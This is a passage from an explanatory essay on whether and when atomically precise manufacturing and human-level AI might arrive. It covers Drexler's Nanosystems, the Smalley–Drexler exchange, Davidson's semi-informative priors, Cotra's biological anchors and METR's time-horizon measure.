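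Drexler's *Nanosystems* first works out how the properties of machines change as they shrink, how far heat shakes a part out of position, how often parts break or react wrongly, and how much energy moving parts lose. Drexler uses these results to design rods, bearings, gears, motors and mechanical logic gates, then combines them into devices that sort and join molecules, and finally into a complete manufacturing system that can make more manufacturing systems. He then looks for a way to build this system by working backwards through simpler, softer predecessors to machines that chemists might make from proteins or similar molecules.

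Much of the promised performance comes from the machines' small size. If a moving part keeps the same speed but travels a millionth of the distance, it completes each movement a million times as often. Each movement handles material in proportion to the machine's mass, so a kilogram of tiny machines can process a million times as much per second as a kilogram of large ones. The parts don't need to move fast. A tip that travels 100 nanometres out and back a million times a second averages 0.2 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace.

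Engineers normally show that a design works by building it. Drexler couldn't do this, because the tools to build his machines don't exist, so he used a method he calls theoretical applied science. The aim is to find a lower bound on what is possible. The designer chooses a device that is easy to analyse, leaves wide safety margins and accepts worse performance than a real engineer would. If well-tested physics implies that even this clumsy device would work, future engineers should be able to do at least as well. Drexler has compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik, when people could calculate that a rocket would reach orbit long before anyone had designed its valves.

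This method gives the advocate an advantage, because one workable design is enough to prove feasibility, while a critic has to rule out every design. But the comparison with spaceflight overstates the case, because rockets were already flying before Sputnik, whereas nobody has made most of the parts in *Nanosystems*. A complete factory also needs all its subsystems to work together, and a single overlooked effect could make a whole family of designs unworkable. Even a stable arrangement of atoms may be impossible to make. A diamond gear might last for ever once it existed, but there might be no sequence of reactions that produces it.

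### Holding a part still

Heat is a good test of the method because the calculation is short and its result is easy to check. According to AccessScience, a McGraw Hill reference work, thermal vibration at room temperature disturbs the position of nanoscale parts far more than quantum uncertainty does. For a diamond part ten nanometres across on a fairly stiff support, the thermal effect is about forty times larger.

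A part on its support behaves like a weight on a spring. At a given temperature, the average energy stored in the spring is the same whether it is stiff or soft, so a stiff spring moves less:

½ × *k* × (mean squared displacement) = ½ × *k*_B × *T*

typical displacement = √(*k*_B × *T* / *k*)

Here *k* is the stiffness in newtons per metre, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *k*_B × *T* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by a stiffness of 10 N/m and taking the square root gives 0.02 nanometres. A stiffness of 0.1 N/m gives 0.2 nanometres. A carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the stiff support holds a part to within a small fraction of a bond length, but on the soft one the part can move further than the distance to the next atom.

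The typical displacement is a standard deviation, so the bell curve shows how often a part strays further in a given direction:

| Stiffness | Typical displacement at 300 K | Share of the time off by more than 0.15 nm | Share of the time off by more than 0.075 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 46% | 71% |
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 2% | 24% |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | About 1 part in 6 trillion | About 1 part in 4,000 |

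The bottom row shows that the error rate depends heavily on the reaction. If a tool does harm only when it is a whole bond length out of place, a stiffness of 10 N/m is ample. If half a bond length is enough to cause a mistake, one operation in 4,000 might fail, which is far too many. Suppose a part contains a billion atoms, each placed in one operation. In diamond, that is a cube about 180 nanometres wide. About 90% of such parts would be perfect at one error in ten billion operations, but only about one part in 22,000 would be at one error in a hundred million. A factory could tolerate some flawed parts by testing them or including spares, and Drexler's designs rely on such redundancy. Shvydun and colleagues still regard scaling up as a huge barrier, because building large things from the bottom up creates many more places where something can fail.

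The stiffness in the formula is that of the whole loop of parts connecting the tool to the object it is working on, as Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) emphasises. Three parts in a row with a stiffness of 30 N/m each give 10 N/m overall. If one of them has a stiffness of only 0.1 N/m, the stiffness of the whole loop is slightly less than 0.1 N/m, however rigid the others are.

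The amount of thermal motion therefore depends heavily on the material. If an arm 50 nanometres long and 10 nanometres thick is fixed at one end and made of a fairly stiff protein, its free end has a bending stiffness of about 0.04 N/m and moves by 0.3 nanometres. The same arm in diamond has a stiffness of about 20 N/m and moves by 0.014 nanometres. This is why Drexler wants to end up with diamond-like machines, and why he expects his proposed first step, a printer made of biological molecules, to be accurate only to about a nanometre.

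So heat doesn't rule out atomic positioning, and scanning probe microscopes do it at room temperature. But the calculation assumes that a stiff arm is available. Placing single carbon atoms requires such an arm, and the obvious way to make one that small and stiff is to place carbon atoms. The calculation also doesn't show that a tool in the right position will cause the right reaction, and this question became the main subject of a famous public argument.

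### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, and he thought an assembler would have to control them all. Its fingers would be too fat to fit into that space, because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

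Drexler answered in an open letter, printed at the start of the exchange in Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a *Chemical & Engineering News* cover story. He wrote that his proposals had never included such fingers. The machinery would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and its atoms would need no separate handling because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. The 1981 paper already describes positioning reactive groups, which supports his account.

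Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make a wide range of materials, but not steel, titanium or silicon crystals. He argued that Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used enzymes, and that if they worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

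Drexler replied that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together, and would contain no enzymes. These machines would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do some of what a solvent or catalyst does. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the position, the molecules or the surroundings, or make something different.

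In his last letter, Smalley called this a "pretend world where atoms go where you want". He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually make them react, but mostly not in the way you want. For the reaction you want, all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

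Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's claim that any such system needs a liquid also looks too strong. Manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas at low pressure, without liquid or enzymes, although they can't choose where each atom goes. Smalley's point about the list of reactions is much harder to dismiss. Drexler's calculations suggested that suitable reactions would be reliable, but he couldn't point to a working set of them. A dozen might be enough if together they could build diamond-like parts of any shape, but the set can't lack an essential step. Only detailed simulation and experiment can show whether such a set exists, and the letters contained neither. Nobody whom Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

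Smalley also worried that stories about runaway robots were frightening children and endangering support for nanotechnology, while Drexler worried that falsely calling a technology of great military importance impossible would leave the United States unprepared for it. These worries may explain the tone of the letters, but they don't affect whether the chemistry works.

### Jones and Moriarty

Richard Jones's criticisms are more careful than Smalley's. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but he doubts that engineers can shrink the rigid parts of ordinary machinery to the molecular scale, where different forces dominate.

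One difficulty is that atoms on the surface of a part lack neighbours on one side and may rearrange themselves. In a diamond cube two nanometres wide, roughly a third of the atoms are on the surface. Jones gives the example of very small diamond spheres, whose outer layer or two turns into graphite. A gear whose teeth changed shape like this would be useless. The usual proposed solution is to cap the surface with hydrogen. Adamantane, a molecule of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond and capped with hydrogen, is so stable that it melts at 270°C and crystallises again unchanged. Capping is a good solution for finished parts, but during construction the machinery has to remove hydrogen wherever it adds carbon, so the unfinished part always has some bare, reactive sites.

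Surfaces also attract each other strongly at this scale, which could make moving parts stick or waste energy as heat. Drexler's bearings avoid much of this in theory by using surfaces whose atomic bumps don't line up, so that the forces on different atoms nearly cancel and the parts slide easily. His calculations include several ways the bearings would still lose energy, but Jones is less confident that such calculations include everything that matters.

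Jones also points out that cells make use of thermal motion. Proteins are floppy, and many rely on random jostling to bring molecules together or to change shape. Evolution has had billions of years to improve these machines, so perhaps soft designs are better at this scale. Drexler's supporters reply that evolution had to start from wet, soft materials and improve them in small steps, so it could never have reached a rigid machine in a vacuum. Both claims may be true, since soft machines could work best in warm water and rigid ones in a vacuum. The difficulty is getting from soft machines to rigid ones.

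The thermal calculation shows how large that step is. A soft machine can't hold a small molecule steady enough to place it by position alone, but it could place larger building blocks that align themselves once they are close enough, as many biological molecules do. If those blocks formed a stiffer material, the next machine could place smaller blocks more accurately, and so on. At some stage the process would have to leave the water. The machinery would then need a sealed interior that lets in the right molecules and keeps out everything else, including water and oxygen. Drexler devotes part of *Nanosystems* to stages like these, but Jones doubts this transition.

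Philip Moriarty rejects the idea that people will be able to build large objects atom by atom from any material, and thinks molecular manufacturing would be feasible only for a limited range. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how far this differs from Drexler's view, since Drexler also discusses only a limited range. Carbon alone can form diamond, graphite and nanotubes, so a few materials might still allow many products. Moriarty's objection would seriously weaken the case for molecular manufacturing if the workable range excluded materials the factory itself needs, such as those for good bearings or electrical parts.

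### What the official reviews concluded

Two scientific bodies considered molecular manufacturing in the years after the Smalley exchange. Britain's Royal Society dismissed it in a 2004 report on nanotechnology, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. The report discusses the subject on only two pages. According to Open Philanthropy, those pages cite Drexler and Smalley's letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of the chemist George Whitesides. They seem to be about the tiny mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* rather than the factories of *Nanosystems*.

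The remark about the literature is odd, because in 1995 the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions* published one of the papers that Drexler later cited against Smalley. But the paper was theoretical, and the society may have meant experimental evidence, in which case the remark was fair.

In 2006, the US National Research Council reviewed the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the request of Congress. Its committee spent four pages on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing and didn't reach a verdict. It found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates, energy efficiency or range of reactions that such systems would eventually attain. Drexler's work was hard to assess partly because it fell outside both conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs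 things that people can build more or less immediately. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical models.

This conclusion is sensible, but either side could easily read too much into it. Four pages aren't enough to check a long technical book thoroughly, so the committee's not finding a flaw is only modest support for Drexler. The committee also declined to predict performance, which is much weaker than finding that the technology is impossible. The five people Open Philanthropy spoke to in 2014 and 2015 mostly thought some form of APM was feasible in principle, but two of them were Drexler and Phoenix, and it wasn't clear which capabilities the others had in mind.

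### Snodin's probabilities

Snodin has put rough numbers on all this. He calls them unstable, and they are most useful for showing how the pieces fit together:

| Technology | Chance that it is feasible |
|---|---|
| Core APM | Certain, since ribosomes exist |
| Complex APM | 50% |
| Consequential APM, if complex APM is feasible | 10% to 50% |
| Consequential APM overall | 5% to 25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology of any kind | 20% to 70% |

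The overall figure for consequential APM is the product of the two rows above it. Snodin knows of no convincing argument that complex APM is impossible, but he wouldn't be very surprised if it were. For instance, atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, and there may be no way to arrange them into all the parts a factory needs. A complex system could also work without being consequential, because it broke down too often, cost too much to maintain or had no design that took advantage of its theoretical strengths. Cost matters again here because the definition of consequential APM includes a price limit.

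Advanced nanotechnology includes consequential APM, so it must be at least as likely. Snodin rates it about three times as likely. If we take the middle of each range, 45% and 15%, two-thirds of the probability of advanced nanotechnology comes from designs other than the one people have debated for decades. Proof that consequential APM is impossible would lower the chance of advanced nanotechnology only from 45% to about 35%. That seems like a lot of confidence in machines that nobody has described in any detail, although engineers often reach a goal by a route that early theorists didn't foresee.

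Snodin counts it in Drexler's favour that nobody has shown APM to be infeasible despite some attention to the question. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people have tried. A chemist who decides that *Nanosystems* is wrong has little to gain from writing a rebuttal, since other chemists would learn nothing from it about their own work, and Smalley's attempt didn't help his reputation. Suppose somebody starts out thinking APM is 50% likely to be feasible. If they think there would be a 90% chance of a convincing refutation by now if APM were infeasible, the lack of one should raise their estimate to 91%. If they put that chance at 30%, which seems closer to the truth, their estimate should rise only to 59%.

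Snodin's range for advanced nanotechnology also extends on both sides of 50%. If feasibility is below 50%, there is no overall median date, because the probability of arrival never reaches a half. Just above 50%, the median is very sensitive to the estimate of feasibility. At 70%, it is the year in which the probability of arrival, if the technology is feasible, reaches about 71%. At 55%, it is the year in which that probability reaches 91%, which could be centuries later. A small change in the feasibility estimate can therefore eliminate a median that was centuries away, while hardly changing the probability of arrival by 2040 or 2100. For such a technology, it is better to give the probability of arrival by a particular date.

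### Whether human-level AI is feasible

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, because it is a physical system that has general intelligence, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. There is no comparable natural example of complex APM.

A few thinkers deny that a computer could do what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm could achieve. Most AI researchers are unconvinced. Even if he were right, the brain is a physical object, so a sufficiently advanced civilisation could presumably build another kind of machine that used the same physics. High-level machine intelligence, however, has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Nothing in nature shows that computer chips can achieve this, although the falling cost of computing makes it plausible.

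AI lacks an agreed design. Drexler can describe a finished nanotechnology factory in detail but can't build the early machines needed to make it. AI companies, by contrast, have working systems that keep getting better, but no accepted theory of whether the same methods will lead to human-level intelligence.

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He still holds that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He thinks a machine needs a model of how the world works, learned largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He considers text a poor substitute because, by the age of four, a child has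 taken in at least as much data through its eyes as there is in the text used to train a large model.

LeCun has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each word has a small, independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1% and 10,000 words, that is about one in 22,000. As with the similar calculation for the billion-atom part, the formula doesn't apply to a system that can find and correct its mistakes. Newer models learn through trial and error to work through a problem at length, check their steps and start again if necessary. They often solve hard problems with answers of many thousands of words, so most of their errors can't be irretrievable.

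The argument about sensory data has weaknesses as well. Children blind from birth receive almost no visual data, yet they still develop general intelligence. In 2022 LeCun predicted that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he expected.

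His case is stronger where skills are hard to put into words. AI is still much worse at physical work than at writing or mathematics, and a model needs far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Most models also don't keep learning from their work as an employee would. More data and computing power might fix these weaknesses, or the weaknesses might be signs that something basic is missing. The success of recent models makes the first view more plausible than it was in 2022, but success at tasks with clear right answers is limited evidence about other tasks.

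It may be hard to tell whether LeCun is right about language models, because many systems called by that name already learn from images, use software tools and train by trial and error. If a later version reaches human level, he could reasonably say that it is no longer just a language model. He also expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route, and has founded a company to pursue one. Even someone fully convinced by him would therefore have reason to expect AGI later, but not to think it less feasible.

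In 2022, Snodin thought APM was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than machine learning was for AGI. That view is harder to defend now that machine-learning systems do a lot of professional programming, while the factory in *Nanosystems* is still only a design.

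## Estimating arrival from how long people have tried

Someone who knows nothing about protein machines or neural networks can still estimate when APM or AGI will arrive by using a reference class and how long people have been trying. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. If a quarter of comparable projects succeeded within a century, a reasonable first guess is that a new one has a 25% chance of doing so. People can use this method while experts still disagree about the design.

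### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest version doesn't need a reference class. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, prove the general result. For a technology that nobody has built, every trial so far is a failure, which makes the proof shorter. Let *q* be the unknown chance of success each year. The probability of *m* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)^*m*, so after *m* failures each value of *q* gets weight in proportion to (1 − *q*)^*m*. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of *q*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

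∫ *q*(1 − *q*)^*m* d*q* ÷ ∫ (1 − *q*)^*m* d*q* = 1 / (*m* + 2)

The chance of success on the next trial is 1/2 before the first trial, 1/3 after one failure and 1/72 after seventy. To cover several years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the product from 1. Most terms cancel, so after *m* years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next *n* years is *n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

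AI researchers usually date their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) counted 64 years without success up to 2020 and 16 more years up to 2036. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 16/81 chance of arriving by 2036, or about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. The estimate starts out so optimistic that it is still too optimistic after 64 failures. It also depends on how long we say each trial lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* proposes a version without this flaw.

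The underlying problem is assuming that every value of *q* is equally likely. As *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, this makes a value between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, yet many real processes rarely succeed.

People often use Laplace's rule without realising it when they guess that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson's counterexample is a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down next month, because we know how long buildings usually last.

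### Starting from a lower probability

Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, *p*, chosen to suit the kind of project. Laplace's rule works as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but uses 1/*p* − 1 imaginary failures. With *p* at 1/300, that is 299 of them. After *m* real failures, the chance of success next year is 1 / (1/*p* + *m*), and the same cancelling gives:

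P(success in the next *n* years) = *n* / (1/*p* − 1 + *m* + *n*)

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The formula also makes *p* easy to interpret. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that, before anyone starts, the estimated chance of success within 299 years is 50%.

The number of imaginary successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If *p* is 1/100, fifty failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found one imaginary success the most reasonable. He also considered half a success, which lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6% when *p* is 1/300.

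We can apply the formula to both technologies for the 14 years from 2026 to 2040. We can count 70 years without success for AI and 40 for APM, starting from the publication of *Engines of Creation* in 1986. With *p* at 1/300, the formula gives 14/383 for AGI and 14/353 for APM.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2040 | APM by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
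| 1/100 | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

For most values of *p*, the method gives APM slightly better odds than advanced AI, because people have been trying and failing to build it for fewer years. Hardly anybody who follows the two fields would agree. The odds are nearly equal because the method ignores how fast each field is progressing.

The table also shows that a long record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems. With *p* at 1/300, seventy failures reduce the chance of success next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. If you expected a project to take centuries, you shouldn't be very surprised that it is still unfinished after decades. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a very low estimate for 2036. Anyone whose estimate is well below 5% must have another reason, such as having thought from the start that AGI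 would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The figure for APM is too high for two reasons. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained research effort, so a year without research doesn't count. Few organisations have ever worked towards APM. If each year counts as a tenth of a trial, both before and after 2026, the 4.0% falls to about 0.5%. The formula also assumes that success will come eventually. Snodin gave complex APM a 50% chance of being feasible, which would halve either figure.

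### Where Davidson's first-trial probability came from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p* for AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Suggested *p* | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | In 11 successful examples, the median time to completion was 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
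| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high *p* for all of them would imply more breakthroughs per decade than seems realistic | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history, with more progress per year in recent times | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 unsolved conjectures is solved in a given year | About 1/170 | Least |

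The best data is about mathematical conjectures, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. The most relevant reference class includes only successes, leaving out fields where people tried and failed. Davidson allowed for this by making his conservative estimate much lower than a 75-year median would suggest. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". This gives a probability between 1.5% and 9% that AGI arrives between 2020 and 2036, with a central estimate of about 4%.

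His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Someone who thinks AGI is more like immortality than powered flight will choose a much lower *p*, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

APM fits some of these classes about as well as AGI does. A comment on Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, says the same prior should also work for mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. But Davidson avoided giving AGI a tiny *p* mainly because a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build it. That is much less true of APM, so 1/300 is probably too high for it.

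### Counting research and computing power instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much research AGI would take, and because each advance in a field tends to need more work than the last.

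He assumed that research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development between 1930 and 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so he counted one year of AI research as roughly two and a half typical years. The 16 years to 2036 then become about 40, and the 64 years of failure become about 159. This gives an estimate of 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, which is twice the figure from calendar years rather than two and a half times, because the years of failure are scaled up too.

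This version starts to give different estimates for the two technologies. Counting from 2026, it gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving by 2040 if research keeps growing at 11% a year. APM would have about a 1% chance if research on it grew by only 1% a year, a growth rate invented for this example because good data is lacking.

Davidson then tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To compare computing power with research, he used image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

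He assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He then put the chance of AGI by that year at 7% if the most expensive training run cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

Davidson also made estimates using biology. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ by age thirty. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about a third as many. One estimate gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run reached 10²⁴ operations. Another gave it an even chance by 10⁴¹, a guess at all the computation that animal nervous systems have done over evolution. Davidson didn't literally believe either estimate but thought they were useful for comparison. Averaging all the versions based on computing power gave about 15%.

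To combine the estimates, he initially put 30% of the weight on calendar years, 30% on research, 30% on computing power and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely by 2020, since AGI hadn't arrived by then.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high cases each combine several cautious or several bold assumptions, so Davidson considers both of them quite extreme.

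### The estimate after 2025 and 2026

Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and no system has clearly met that definition. Taken literally, his model therefore gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability now than it did in 2021, even though AI has improved greatly since then.

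This happens because the model counts improvements in AI only if they amount to AGI, so every year before then is another failure. More spending on AI does raise the estimate, and spending has grown faster than Davidson's lower assumption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, the amount Davidson had cautiously assumed for the largest training run by 2036. But the spending raises the estimate by the same amount whether it produced a good chatbot or nothing.

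In 2021 Davidson listed writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research among the tasks at which AI wasn't close to matching people. AI systems now do a lot of professional programming and some parts of scientific research, so the gap has narrowed. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI, on a demanding definition, roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of their 80%). Raising the 3.7% from counting years to 20% means judging the recent evidence to be six or seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. This seems a plausible reading of the last few years, so 8% by 2036 now looks low as an overall forecast.

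### Whether the starting point is worth having

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, called the prior "useless", because the idea of a "first trial" of AGI isn't clear-cut and its probability is little help in estimating the probability of later ones. Nothing that happened in 1956 resembled a random trial that could have produced AGI. But we can express the same assumption without trials, as a belief about how long the whole project will take. People can at least debate whether it has an even chance of succeeding within three centuries.

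The start date matters less when *p* is low. With *p* at 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%; 2000 is when a very rich buyer could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers the estimate to 2.3%. With *p* at 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises it from 12% to 19%. For APM, counting from the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on manipulating single atoms, instead of from Drexler's book, lowers the estimate for 2040 only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

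The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a model in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. This assumes we don't know how many breakthroughs are still missing. If we knew that three were missing, and used Laplace's rule for each, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be only 0.8%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much work is left, and Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about that.

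Davidson wanted a starting point. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the resources going into AI and on whether AGI existed yet. We should start with this person's estimate and then look at what AI systems can do. This order is useful because people who begin with the latest demonstration can easily forget how long ambitious projects usually take. However, we don't know how accurate such starting points are. Davidson suggested applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he hadn't done this.

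He also accepts that the method is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as we often can with AI. Forecasters need reference classes more for APM than for AI, even though the method fits APM less well.

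## Estimating arrival from measured progress

When people can measure a project's progress, they can plot the measurements, extend the line and read off the date when it crosses a threshold. They don't have to count every unfinished year as another failure. Chip companies planned this way for decades, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

A forecast like this can go wrong in its metric, its trend or its threshold. The metric has to track the ability that matters. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had outscored people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The trend has to last until it reaches the threshold, and there has to be some reason to expect the technology to arrive at about that point. AI has many metrics and a few strong trends,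 but few good thresholds.

### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential early forecast of this kind in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

She based her threshold on biology, with a range bounded by Davidson's two biological estimates, 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime and 10⁴¹ for evolution. She put 65% of the weight on estimates in between, which start from an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. A larger network needs more training examples, and the computation each example takes depends on how long the network must act before its performance can be measured. A prediction of the next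 word can be checked at once, but the results of running a company might take months to appear, so each example could take millions of times as much computation. The middle of her combined range was around 10³⁵ operations.

She then projected how much computation a developer could afford:

effective computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

In Cotra's central case, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that number doubled every two and a half years. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run reached $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years until it hit 1% of American GDP. If the halving also took two and a half years, the largest run would use the equivalent of about 10²⁹ operations in 2030, 10³³ in 2040 and 10³⁵ in 2046 or 2047. Cotra's full model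 also limited how far hardware and algorithms could improve, and her median arrival date was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this threshold in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and computers work so differently that the computation a brain uses is a very poor guide to how much a machine would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had also based an estimate on the brain in 1988, and it implied human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so her result depends heavily on how she weighted them.

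The assumption about algorithms turned out to be at least as important. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If we put eight months into the simple calculation and change nothing else, it reaches 10³⁵ operations in about 2033, thirteen years earlier.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would be enough, and that such a model might be cheaper to train. The probability she gave to transformative AI arriving by 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%. She now works at METR, a non-profit whose measurements have largely replaced biological anchors in debates about timelines.

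### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures what AI systems can do instead of what goes into them. Its unit is the time a skilled person needs for a task, which lets it put very weak and very strong models on one scale. The procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length.
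2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The first set included 66 tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. A payment-processing program with awkward rules about time zones and currencies was at the other end of the range. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write it.

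The curve in the third step has a simple form. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we treat 16 hours as exact, *b* is 1 and the formula becomes *h* / (*h* + *t*):

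| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 29% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9% |

So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person could do in 16 hours. It also doesn't measure how long the model takes, which may be only minutes.

### The trend and its rival doubling times

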